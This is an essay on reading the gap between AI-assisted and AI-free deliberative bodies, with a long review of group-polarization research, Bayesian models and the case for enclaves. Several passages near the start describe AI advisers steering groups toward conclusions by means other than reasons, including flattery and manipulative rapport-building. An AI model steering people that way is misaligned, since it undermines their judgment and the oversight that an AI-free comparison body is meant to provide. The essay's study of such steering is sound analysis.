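# Group polarization and other errors of unassisted deliberation: reading a gap between AI-assisted and AI-free bodies

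## What can a gap between an AI-assisted and an AI-free body mean?

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh arguments and evidence for competing options before settling on a view. Juries, legislative committees and citizens' assemblies all deliberate, and their organisers can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer members' questions, summarise the discussion or draft a statement that most members might accept. Suppose organisers draw two bodies at random from one population and put the same question to both. The AI-assisted body deliberates with AI advisers, facilitators or mediators. The AI-free, or unassisted, body deliberates without AI advice or facilitation. After some days, the two bodies give different answers.

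If an AI-assisted body and an AI-free body reach different answers, the AI may have led the assisted body to a worse one. But groups also reach bad answers without AI, so the assistance may instead have prevented an error that the AI-free body made. The two answers are consistent with either explanation and with several mixtures of the two.

### Why keep an AI-free body

Interest in this comparison comes largely from people who expect AI to help make very large decisions. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity, once it is reasonably safe from extinction and similar disasters, should work out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. They call this period the long reflection. In an early description, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people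 debating for 10,000 years.

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a September 2018 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, give people arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences. People would keep the judgments of right and wrong, or pass them to machines only gradually. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell very capable AIs to figure out what is right and then do it.

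Stefan Torges, writing in November 2026 in *ForeWord*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, has the impression that thinkers in the field now take seriously a shorter reflection, of weeks or months, because they expect AI to do much of the reflecting. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes reaching viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, in small steps. A leading country would pause frontier AI development for one month. Its decision-makers may then find that they need another month, and they would make each choice with better AI advice than they had before. The whole process might take thousands of years if people insist on doing the reflection themselves, or months if they defer to AI advisers.

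In all these plans, advisers are close to the decision. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill expected people to hand over more of their decisions to AI and to trust their AI advisers more over time. He thought many people do not hold strong views and would be happy for an adviser to guide them one way or another. If so, advisers that leaned slightly one way could sway a great many people. If every group had similar advisers, nobody would notice, because all the groups would be swayed in the same direction. An AI-free body provides a comparison that could reveal the effect.

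An AI-free body is only a partial check, because its members may have talked over the question with an AI for years before the organisers picked them. It may also be less well informed on questions of fact because it deliberates without AI. Torges expects deference to AI to become normal on such questions, because the systems will keep turning out to be right and people who defer quickly will do better than those who do not.

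Torges also raises a more basic doubt. People will have to learn to tell whether an adviser's influence serves or undermines them, and in his view they cannot do so by looking at outcomes. They have to judge the means of influence and the quality of their relationship with the adviser, and the same problem arises in any audit of the AI. An AI-free body gives its organisers an outcome to compare, so if Torges is right, a gap can be a good reason to investigate how the advisers behaved but cannot replace that investigation.

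### Where a gap can come from

At least four things can produce a gap: steering, errors in the AI-free body, better information in the assisted body, and chance.

Steering is an AI moving a group towards a particular conclusion by something other than giving it relevant reasons and information, whether or not anyone intended it. An adviser steers if it grows warmer when members lean one way, or if it always puts the same option at the top of its list. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes several roles in which an AI could steer. It can be a mediator that turns members' written opinions into a group statement, a source of information, or a coach that helps individual members work out and express their views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, warn that a poorly designed assistant could lead users to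 predetermined conclusions, and that coaching carries an added risk of manipulation because it builds rapport.

A gap can also come from better information, which is benign in a way that steering is not. Suppose the question is whether a town should close a street to cars, and the AI finds traffic counts from three similar towns that nobody in the AI-free body has heard of. The assisted body ought to reach a different conclusion, and the gap is then a benefit of the help. Process-only assistance doesn't offer this benefit, because it manages the discussion through summaries, prompts to quiet members or calls for objections, without having or recommending an answer.

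Steering and information can be hard to tell apart. Tessler and colleagues review trials of the Habermas Machine, a mediator built on language models that drafts statements of common ground and revises them after group members criticize them. Groups that used it ended less divided than they began, and in a sample that matched the UK population, groups shifted in similar ways on certain topics. Good arguments that reached many groups would produce that pattern, but so would a slant in the machine's drafts. The researchers found no relationship between bias in the statements and changes in members' views, which is evidence against a slant of the kind they could measure.

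The AI-free body makes errors of its own, and researchers have long studied three of them. In group polarization, a group tends to come out of a discussion with a more extreme version of the view it already leaned towards. In a hidden profile, members can find the best option only by combining facts that they hold separately, and groups often fail to combine them. In a cascade, people each follow those before them and set aside what they privately know or think.

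In *Deliberative Trouble?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrates group polarization with people who tentatively favour stricter gun control and meet to discuss it after a school shooting. They will probably come out favouring it quite enthusiastically. He explains this partly by the limited argument pool, meaning that any group voices only some of the relevant arguments on a question. The danger is greatest in enclave deliberation, where the participants already largely agree. Bodies drawn at random from a divided public are usually not enclaves, and political scientists who analysed 21 Deliberative Polls found that such groups moved, on average, very slightly towards the middle. A random draw can still produce a body that mostly leans one way, especially where the public itself does.

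Group polarization is different from political polarization, which is the splitting of a society into hostile camps. Group polarization happens inside a single group, whose members may agree with one another more at the end than at the start. For example, a body of 25 strangers has polarized in this sense if it starts mildly in favour of a proposal and finishes strongly in favour. Group polarization can also contribute to political polarization, since a society may become more divided when many like-minded groups within it each become more extreme in their own direction.

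Chance is probably the easiest source of a gap to forget. Two random draws from the same population contain different people, and it matters who happens to speak up on the first morning. Organisers can measure how much answers vary for such reasons by running replicate bodies, which are separate groups given the same question, materials and rules.

### The full-consideration position

To say that either body went wrong, we need a standard for where it should have ended. One such standard comes from political scientists who study Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public discusses policy in small groups, with balanced briefing papers and expert panels, and answers the same questionnaire before and after. Their standard does not depend on an outside expert's opinion. It starts from the view each person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which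 is by definition the view that best fits that person's own values and interests. The average of these views across a group's members is the full-consideration position, R.

Nobody observes R, the full-consideration view, and the political scientists acknowledge that even estimating it is tricky. They assume it exists and use it to define how good a view is for the person who holds it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a view's appropriateness is 1 minus its distance from R.

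R also makes it possible to split the gap exactly. Let A be the final position of the AI-assisted body and U the final position of the unassisted one. Then

A − U = (A − R) − (U − R)

R cancels out, so this is true whatever R is. A − R is how far the assisted body is from the full-consideration position, and U − R is how far the AI-free body is from it. The sign of each shows the direction of the error.

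In an invented example, members rate a proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and both bodies start with an average of 6.0. The AI-free body finishes at 7.5 and the assisted body at 6.2, so A − U is −1.3. Both show group polarization, since their averages moved towards the nearer extreme, the AI-free body's by 1.5 points and the assisted body's by only 0.2. For some values of R, but not for others, it would be correct to conclude that the AI kept its members calm while the others talked themselves into enthusiasm.

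| If R is | A − R | U − R | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 0 | +1.3 | The AI-free body overshot; the whole gap is its error |
| 7.5 | −1.3 | 0 | The assisted body fell short; the whole gap is on its side |
| 7.0 | −0.8 | +0.5 | Both erred, in opposite directions |
| 5.0 | +1.2 | +2.5 | Both ended too high, the AI-free body by more |
| 9.0 | −2.8 | −1.5 | Both ended too low, the assisted body by more |

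Every row gives a gap of −1.3, so the gap can't tell us which row is true. The starting point of 6.0 does not help, since people may begin near the middle only because they have not yet thought much about the question. Averaging the two answers is not safe either, because in the last two rows R does not lie between them. If R were 9.0, a compromise at 6.85 would be 2.15 too low.

The terms in the identity also do not fully separate the four sources of a gap. A can differ from R without steering, because the assisted body is still a group of people who can fall into a cascade, and the AI may have given them wrong information in good faith. Better information brings A closer to R, so its benefit shows up as an error of the AI-free body, which lacked the facts. Steering can also leave A at R. An AI that flattered the body's members into the position they would have reached by themselves after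 long thought has still steered them, because steering concerns how people reach a position. This is close to Torges's point about outcomes. Finding out which error occurred takes experiments that vary the help and the rules of discussion, as well as a comparison of final answers.

The identity also treats the two bodies as if they shared one R. They contain different people, so strictly each has its own, R_A for the assisted body and R_U for the AI-free one, and a third term appears:

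A − U = (A − R_A) − (U − R_U) + (R_A − R_U)

Random drawing makes the last term average zero over many pairs of bodies, but it need not be zero in any one pair. Suppose that full-consideration views in the population have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and that each body has 25 members. The standard deviation of R_A − R_U is then 2.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.7 points, which is more than half of the 1.3-point gap. In roughly one pair in three, random drawing alone would make the two full-consideration positions differ by more than 0.7 points. Both bodies started with an average of 6.0, which is some evidence that the draws were similar, but people with quite different values can start at the same number.

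A deeper objection is that R may not be one number even for one person. "Unlimited reflection" has to follow some procedure, and different procedures could lead the same person to different conclusions. Torges argues that no procedure is privileged for questions of value, and that a report of what a person would come to value after reflection is only an input into a choice that the person still has to make. Suppose that one reasonable way of idealising the members' views gives 6.2 and another gives 7.5. By the first standard the AI-free body made the whole error, and by the second the assisted body did. More data on the two bodies would not settle which standard to use.

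MacAskill was more hopeful in the Future of Life Institute podcast. He hoped that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. On that view, disagreement between procedures is evidence about whether the question has a correct answer. The objection is weakest when members share most of their aims but disagree about consequences, such as whether closing the street would cut traffic or only move it. In those cases, unlimited information would largely determine R. R is least certain on what a society should ultimately want, which is the subject of the long reflection.

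## Why do like-minded groups become more extreme when they talk?

In psychologists' experiments, like-minded people usually become more extreme when they talk, a pattern called group polarization. The researcher who first recorded it, in 1961, was only testing whether groups take bigger risks than individuals do. Other researchers needed most of a decade to work out how general the pattern was.

### From the "risky shift" to a "law"

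Before 1961, most people who thought about committees expected them to avoid risk, because members would compromise. James Stoner tested this in his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). He gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve problems in which an imaginary person must choose between a safe option and a risky one with a better possible outcome. In one, somebody with a secure job for life could leave it for a new company with an uncertain future. The students gave the minimum probability of the company being financially sound that they would need to advise the move, so a lower figure meant more willingness to take risks. They answered alone, then had to agree on an answer as a group, and finally answered alone again, knowing they were free to differ from the group.

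*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that twelve of the thirteen groups agreed on answers that were consistently riskier than their members' median answer before discussion. Private opinions also shifted, 39% towards risk and 16% towards caution, while 45% did not change. Other researchers soon found the same "risky shift" in all-male and all-female groups.

Early explanations were about risk itself. One was that people gamble more in a group because they share the responsibility if things go wrong. That could not explain why groups reliably became more cautious on some problems, such as whether a person should marry or whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. A second look at Stoner's data suggested a better explanation, that discussion pushes groups further in whichever direction they already lean. The biggest moves towards risk had come on problems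 where the students already leaned heavily that way, while answers that began near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same effect in political attitudes. French students who thought well of President de Gaulle thought better of him after discussion, and their poor opinion of Americans got worse. According to an overview from EBSCO, they concluded that polarization is likely when people care enough about a subject to feel personally involved. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) credit David Myers and a colleague with stating the general rule in 1972, that discussion makes a group more extreme if all its members lean the same way at the start. They count more than 200 later studies that confirm it in laboratory and field settings.

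Sunstein took his definition of group polarization from Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of this literature. Sunstein called the finding a law and brought it to the attention of lawyers and political theorists. By "law" he meant a statistical regularity with exceptions, but it covers a surprising range of subjects. Moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist after talking to one another. Groups also polarized on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level Sodom lies, and on the attractiveness of people in photographs. The law became prominent enough that Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, treated it as one of two influential objections to democratic deliberation.

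Sunstein separates two effects that the psychological literature often treats as one. A group's official decision can be more extreme than its members' earlier views, and the members' private opinions can also become more extreme. Stoner's students showed both effects, but one can occur without the other. A unanimity rule, for instance, may favour the most stubborn members, and people with extreme views tend to be stubborn. If an AI-free body votes only once, in public, at the end, its organisers can't tell the two effects apart.

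Sunstein adds that two groups can start close together, one tentatively for a proposal and the other tentatively against it, and end up far apart if each talks only among its own members. Two randomly drawn bodies that start on either side of the midpoint could therefore produce a wide gap even if neither used AI.

### Arguments, comparison and confidence

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the persuasive-arguments explanation. Each person knows only some of the available arguments and forms an opinion from those. In discussion, people mostly voice arguments that favour the view they already hold, so members of a like-minded group hear many new reasons for that view and few against it.

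A small invented case shows how strong this can be. Suppose that ten arguments bear on a proposal, all equally weighty, with six for it and four against. Someone who knew all ten would be at +2. A group of five people knows only seven of them. All five know the same argument for and the same argument against, and each also knows one more argument for that the other four have not thought of. Each person therefore starts at +1, with two arguments for and one against. They now take turns to voice the argument that only they know:

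| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| After Ana speaks | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| After Ben speaks | +2 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| After Chloe speaks | +3 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +4 |
| After Dev speaks | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +5 |
| After Eva speaks | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Everyone ends at +5, although the full pool of arguments adds up to +2. Each person offered a relevant argument and each listener weighed it correctly, but nobody in the room knew the other three arguments against. A visitor who voiced all three would bring the group back to +2, and a visitor who knew only one of them would bring it to +4. Spending longer on the argument against that the members already shared would not help, because they had all counted it before they began.

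Experiments support this account. Brauer and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted after reading new arguments without learning what the other group members thought, and another study in which the number and direction of the arguments predicted the size of the shift. The account also explains why people shift less on familiar, long-debated issues, where they have already heard most of the arguments.

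The other classic explanation is social comparison. People want to be seen favourably, both by others and by themselves. On many questions this means being a little further than average in the direction that their group admires. As the psychologist Roger Brown put it, to be virtuous is to differ from the mean "in the right direction and to the right degree". Before discussion, many people underestimate how far the average lies in that direction. Suppose that five people each rate a proposal at 6 out of 10, that each believes the average is 5, and that each likes to be one point more enthusiastic than average. When they learn that the average is 6, all five move to 7.

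Conformity alone would not make a group more extreme, because people who only wanted to fit in would move to the average. The evidence for social comparison comes from experiments in which people learn one another's positions without hearing any reasons. They still become more extreme, though in one early study of risk the shift was only about half as large as after discussion. Sunstein notes that people in these experiments might move because they want to be right, rather than to protect their reputation, since four sensible people favouring something is some evidence for it.

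The invented five also show a weakness in the theory. Once everyone is at 7, each is again only average and has the same reason to move to 8. Taken literally, the process would stop only at the end of the scale. Sunstein suspects that members of a group that meets repeatedly could end up with views more extreme than any of them held at the start. In 1999 he could find no study that had tested this and no adequate explanation of when groups stop becoming more extreme. He guessed that they stop after an outside shock, such as new members with new arguments. This gap in the evidence matters for citizens' assemblies, which may meet over several weekends, because most of the experiments last about an hour.

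In *On a danger of deliberative democracy* (2002), Sunstein describes a newer explanation: people who learn that others share their view become more confident in it, and more confident people tend to hold more extreme views. Someone who is unsure whether a tax is a good idea has reason to stay near the middle. Agreement from five colleagues removes that doubt, even if none of the five knows anything new. Robert Baron and colleagues reported experiments in 1996 in which people's views became more extreme simply because they had been told that others agreed. Confidence also affects who persuades whom, because extreme members usually speak with more assurance than moderate ones, and listeners respond to the assurance as well as to the argument.

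These three explanations all concern what people hear from others, but group members also spend much of a discussion voicing their own opinions. Brauer and colleagues suspected that this matters. They had 204 students rate ten political issues, then formed 35 groups of four whose members leaned the same way on at least five of them. Members talked only in pairs, with 30 seconds for each speaker, and a fixed schedule set who told whom about which issue. A student might state an opinion on one issue six times and on another not at all. The schedule kept the number of times students spoke on an issue almost unrelated to the number of times they heard about it (correlation 0.06).

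Repeating an opinion reliably made it more extreme. The effect was larger in groups whose members adopted one another's arguments. In a second experiment, the researchers told some groups to do this and others to avoid it, and repetition again had more effect where members echoed one another. An assembly that asks every table to report back, and then every spokesperson to restate the table's view, may have a similar effect.

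Psychologists argued for years about whether persuasive arguments or social comparison causes the shift. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone adequately explain it. The critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron thought that people move because of comparison and that arguments make the move easier. In a 1986 meta-analysis, which pooled the statistical results of 33 independent tests from 21 articles, Isenberg concluded that both mechanisms operate together and that persuasive arguments have the larger effects. These effects come from experiments that each isolated one mechanism, so we cannot use them to predict how many points a group of citizens will move in an ordinary discussion.

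Groups split into two opposed camps give a clearer test of the theories. If members mainly compare themselves with their own side, the camps should move further apart as they talk. If members are mainly persuaded by arguments, the camps should move closer together, because each side hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with such groups, involving 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The convergence was weakest on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard the arguments. Sunstein describes similar results from groups of six, split three against three. Members converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on prominent public questions, such as capital punishment.

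A more general complaint about the standard theories is that they predict too much. According to *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020), they imply that every like-minded group will polarize on a matter of judgment, however its members' opinions are initially distributed. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) adds that nobody has worked out how the two mechanisms fare against stronger forces in the same discussion, such as pressure to agree and majority influence. As a result, the theories cannot readily predict what a particular group will do.

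Conformity to a majority can look like polarization. Suppose that six people rate a proposal 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 and 2, for an average of 7. If the two doubters move to 9 and the others do not change, the average rises to 9. By the usual measure the group has polarized, although nobody is more extreme than the majority was at the start. Anyone who compares bodies by their averages should therefore look at the individual ratings as well.

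The setting also affects how far people shift. They shift less when the advocates of a position are unfriendly, and more when they feel that the group shares a common fate or faces a rival. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, some students worked on computers in separate rooms while others sat facing each other in one office. The researchers told some students that they were taking part as members of a group, all first-year psychology students, and did not stress this to the rest. Polarization was greatest among students in separate rooms who were told this, and smallest among students in separate rooms who were not. It made no significant difference to students who sat face to face. *Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication*, which reports two more laboratory experiments, also suggests that removing visual cues can raise polarization. If the AI-assisted body types to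 its mediator while the AI-free body meets around a table, the medium may account for part of any gap between them.

### The Colorado experiment

Much of the early evidence comes from students in laboratories. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports an experiment in which ordinary citizens discussed live political questions. The researchers recruited 63 people in two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, and formed ten groups, each drawn from a single city. Every group spent 15 minutes on each of three questions: whether the United States should sign an international treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants privately rated their agreement before and after the discussion.

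In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group moved further in the direction it already leaned. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative. After three-quarters of an hour of talk, the average distance between the two sides had grown by about 36%, from 4.59 points to 6.24. Opinions within groups also became more alike, and the median spread fell by about two fifths, from 1.17 to 0.69.

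The 30 discussions were not independent, because the same six or so people held three in a row and one forceful member could have swayed all three. The odds for independent coin tosses, about 3 in 100,000 that 26 or more would go the same way, therefore do not strictly apply. There were only ten groups, five from each side if the cities had equal shares, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

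The design also made polarization likely. The researchers screened participants so that the Boulder groups were liberal and the Colorado Springs groups were conservative. This made them enclaves, unlike the more mixed groups in the 21 Deliberative Polls that *Deliberative Distortions* analysed. The Colorado groups also had no moderator who might have asked for the other side's case, and no briefing papers that set it out. Fifteen minutes is enough for members to say what they already think, but perhaps not enough for anyone to come up with a good objection.

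The researchers also asked the groups to reach a consensus if they could, which probably accounts for some of the narrowing within groups. The request explains the movement away from the middle less well, because members who compromised evenly would have met at their starting average. However, a minority that gave way to a more extreme majority would have raised the average, as in the six ratings above. The second ratings were private, so the shift was not only a matter of what people were willing to say in front of the group.

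The Colorado result still shows what a few like-minded people do when nobody manages their discussion, as happens in many real meetings. Not all like-minded groups polarize, though. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had groups decide how to divide money, and deliberation moderated people's preferences.

### Mock juries and punitive damages

Juries that set punitive damages are a useful test outside politics, because the jurors have no party to be loyal to and their decision is a number. Punitive damages are money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The jurors gave their own judgments before deliberating, and the researchers compared each jury's verdict with the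 median of its members' earlier judgments.

When jurors rated how severely the defendant deserved to be punished, on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, the juries polarized as the theory predicts. Deliberation raised the ratings in juries whose members started high and lowered them in juries whose members started low.

When juries awarded money, by contrast, deliberation tended to raise the award above the median juror's figure, even when jurors had started with low figures. In 27% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as the highest figure any juror had proposed before the discussion. A majority winning over the minority cannot explain awards above that highest figure. Individuals' awards were erratic, and juries' awards were even more so.

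Sunstein and colleagues attribute the upward shift to what they call a rhetorical asymmetry. In a case against a large company, someone who wants a higher award can say that the jury needs to send a powerful signal or get the company's attention. Equally stirring arguments for a lower award are harder to find. When the researchers asked law students at the University of Chicago, a substantial majority agreed that, other things being equal, a higher award was easier to argue for than a lower one.

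This error differs from the one in the table of five speakers, where the group went astray because it knew too few arguments on one side. The jurors might know every argument and still drift upwards, because their culture makes one side's arguments sound stronger. Sunstein suspects that criminal sentencing and tax cuts have similar asymmetries, though he says little is known about when they occur. The difference matters for the design of an AI-free body because chance differences in who attends show up as differences between replicate bodies, but a rhetorical asymmetry would push all of them the same way and make their agreement falsely reassuring.

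## Is a move towards an extreme always an error?

A jury that raises its award because high figures are easier to argue for has probably made a mistake. But a group that polarizes has not necessarily made one, so a move towards an extreme is not enough reason to dismiss an AI-free body's answer.

The case for dismissing these shifts as errors starts from the finding that discussion moves like-minded groups further in the direction they already leaned. That lean is only the opinion members happened to bring with them. If an observer can predict the shift from the lean alone, the argument goes, the shift cannot be a response to reasons, so it is an error. Sunstein comes close to this argument when he warns that a group may do far worse by deliberating than by taking the median of its members' earlier views. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) adds that if talk makes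 liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative, it is unlikely to have done good in both cases.

The finding is not general enough to support the argument. In an English Deliberative Poll that Sunstein describes, the share of people who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. In another poll, support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36% to 57%. Nobody could have predicted either reversal from the starting lean. On many other questions in these polls, however, people came to hold their existing convictions more strongly. When an AI-free body has moved further in the direction it already leaned, dismissing its answer for that reason assumes that a lean is no evidence about the reasons behind it.

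### What five people who agree are entitled to believe

Suppose five members of a body each think it 70% likely (odds of 7 to 3) that closing a street to cars would cut traffic across the town. Each began at 50% and moved to 70% after learning something.

If each of the five members learned something different, and the pieces of evidence are independent, the members should multiply their odds under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Evidence is independent here if one piece being misleading makes the others no more likely to be. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying five of these gives about 69 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. An observer would record the move from 70% to near certainty as group polarization, although no member had made a mistake.

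Now suppose that all five read the same newspaper article. They have one piece of evidence between them, and 70% is as correct after the discussion as it was before. If they treat one another's agreement as new evidence, they count the article five times and arrive at the same 98.6%. They will then be almost sure of a conclusion that is wrong three times in ten. Most real groups fall somewhere between the two cases:

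| Separate sources behind the five opinions | Confidence that pooling justifies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 92.7% |
| 4 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

These figures depend on the 50% starting point. If all five had started at 60%, that shared starting point would count only once, and five independent pieces of evidence would justify about 93%.

Glaeser and Sunstein derive the same result for estimates on a scale. In their example, three people receive signals of 0, 1 and 2. The signals are so unreliable that each person should estimate only a fifth of their own signal's value, which gives separate estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Three signals together are more reliable than one, so the correct pooled estimate is about 0.43, which is more extreme than any member's separate estimate.

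Glaeser and Sunstein do not think real groups usually reason this well. They suggest that people are "Credulous Bayesians", who treat the opinions they hear as unbiased and independent even when the speakers share a source or want to please the group. They prove that this habit makes a group's beliefs more extreme and less accurate, while its members underestimate their error. A larger group can do worse than a smaller one. Ten credulous readers of the newspaper article would reach 99.98% confidence, though 70% was still correct.

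They believe this explains the Colorado experiment better than rational learning does, because the liberals of Boulder and the conservatives of Colorado Springs told others in their own groups little that was new. The public had already debated affirmative action and same-sex unions at length, and few participants knew much about the technical details of climate change. This is plausible, but people can follow a national debate for years without hearing the argument that their neighbour finds decisive. A record of which arguments were new to which members would be stronger evidence.

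### Models in which polarization is rational

Several economists and philosophers have built models in which polarization is rational. *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006) considers a group whose members all want the same thing and pool everything they know. It shows that, without some limit on the kind of information members may hold, their separate recommendations place no constraint on the right group decision. Five people who each recommend a plan may be right to reject it together, since facts that look harmless separately can together show that the plan is bad. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) gives conditions under which the best decisions of such groups are more extreme than those of individuals. These results describe what a perfect exchange of information would justify, but members of public bodies often want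 different things and keep some of what they know to themselves.

Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, simulated 1,000 groups of people who could learn only from one another. They began slightly inclined to believe a claim, had some trust in one another, and spoke up once they were confident enough. After ten rounds, virtually everyone was close to certain of the claim. Trust grew as well, because hearing an expected message made listeners trust the speaker more, which gave the speaker's next message more effect.

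Olsson concludes that even ideally rational people will predictably polarize. But his simulated people resemble the newspaper readers, because they learn nothing from outside the room yet treat every message as independent evidence. Olsson interprets the messages as new arguments, which would make some rise in confidence reasonable. However, he concedes that after a few rounds the messages are no longer independent signs of the truth, and he defends treating them as independent partly because real people do so by default. That may be so, but a model built on that assumption describes a common mistake well.

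Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, raise the same objection and add that growing trust makes the double counting worse. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, reports a test in which other researchers stopped simulated people from sending another message until they had received new information from outside. The groups still split into opposed camps that were each certain. The restriction prevents one person from gaining influence by repetition, but two people can still pass on what they both heard from a third.

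Olsson also argues that deliberation can make a group more accurate on average while dividing it. In one of his examples, John starts out 10% confident of something true and Mary 75% confident. They listen to the same source, which John comes to distrust and Mary comes to trust, and they end near 0% and 100%. Average confidence in the truth rises from 42.5% to about 50%, but John is now nearly certain that the true claim is false.

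Assaad and Hahn simulated 50 people who never counted the same evidence twice, forgot nothing and interpreted each item identically. Ten of them each started with a different piece of evidence. When people passed on items at random, or mostly the latest item they had heard, everybody ended up with all ten and reached the same conclusion. When people passed on only the item that best supported their current view, the exchange soon stopped and beliefs stayed scattered. The scatter was greatest when each person talked to only two others and the evidence was evenly balanced. Beliefs then covered nine-tenths of the range from 0% to 100%, although anyone who knew all the evidence would have been at 50%. This is division rather than group polarization, but it shows how badly careful reasoners can go wrong when they offer only their best argument. An assembly that spends most of its time at small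 separate tables has some of the same structure.

A different defence of polarization concerns people's predictions about themselves. In the example of the five members, suppose Ana is at 70% and does not yet know what Ben thinks. If his evidence is as good as hers, there is a 58% chance that he agrees, which would take her to 84.5%, and a 42% chance that he disagrees, which would take her back to 50%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is her current 70%. An organiser who picked Ben because he agrees with Ana can predict that her confidence will rise, but Ana cannot. A rational person's confidence now must equal the average of the rational confidence they expect to have later, a requirement that philosophers call Reflection.

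In practice, people can often predict how their own views will shift. The philosopher Kevin Dorst knew before opening them that a book by Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that one by Thomas Piketty would make him less so. Under the standard theory, such a predictable shift is irrational. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), which shares its title with Assaad and Hahn's paper, Dorst argues that it can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how to respond to it.

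Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. A fair coin decides whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make a word. Someone who finds "planet" becomes certain that there is a word, while someone who finds nothing may have missed one. In one version of the model, there is no word half the time, the player finds a word a quarter of the time, and she misses one a quarter of the time. Dorst holds that her rational confidence that there is a word is 1 if she finds it, 1/3 if there is none, and 2/3 if she misses it, because the string then looks like a word and she should be sensitive to that. Her average confidence is 7/12, or about 58%, although she knew from the start that the chance was 50%.

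The forum post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* objects that this leaves unclear what the player has observed. If she knows only that her search failed, her confidence should be 1/3 whether or not there is a word, and the average returns to 50%. A comment on the post proposes a bet against anyone who expects their own confidence to rise in this way. The bettor buys a ticket from them that pays a dollar on heads, and they agree in advance on the price of a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, set at the lower figure they expect to accept later. Together the tickets cost the bettor 98 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. Dorst proves that nobody can trap his kind of believer with ordinary bets, so she would presumably refuse to fix the later price in advance. Another reader asks why she would refuse a price that she expects to find fair. The disagreement is ultimately about whether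 people can be rationally required to respond to a clue when they cannot tell whether they have seen it.

Dorst applies the idea to groups by supposing that people recognise good arguments as good more easily than they recognise bad ones as bad. A good argument then raises a listener's confidence more than a bad one lowers it. In one illustration, hearing an argument that is equally likely to be good or bad raises a listener's confidence from 50% to 53% on average. In his simulations, people who heard a hundred arguments for a claim moved far from people who heard a hundred against it, but those who always spotted flaws did not drift. Dorst calls the model speculative. If it is right, an AI-free body that examines arguments closely should shift less than one that does not.

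Even then, Dorst's account would only clear the members of blame. He accepts that a series of reasonable steps can lead to a badly distorted view, as it did for the five speakers in the earlier table.

### The case for enclaves

Some theorists of democracy think that like-minded people should sometimes deliberate among themselves, in what Sunstein calls enclaves, and he provides many of their arguments. In mixed groups, high-status members tend to speak first and have more influence, while low-status members hold back, partly because they doubt their own abilities and partly because they fear retribution. Sunstein cites research in which mixed groups gave women's ideas less weight and sometimes suppressed them altogether. People in this position may need to deliberate in enclaves to find out what they think. He suggests that enclaves made many social movements possible, perhaps including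 feminism, the civil rights movement, religious conservatism and environmentalism. The philosopher Nancy Fraser made a similar argument in 1990 about what she called subaltern counterpublics, in which members of subordinated groups work out their own accounts of their interests and needs.

American abolitionists are a hard case for anyone who thinks that moving to an extreme is always an error. In the 1830s they were a small minority demanding an immediate end to slavery, and most white Americans thought them fanatical. Sunstein thinks group polarization probably helped fuel their movement, yet the abolitionists were right about slavery. Meanwhile the House of Representatives, a more mixed body, had rules from 1836 to 1844 that set antislavery petitions aside without debate. Its members were nearer the middle of white opinion partly because they had shut out the arguments against slavery.

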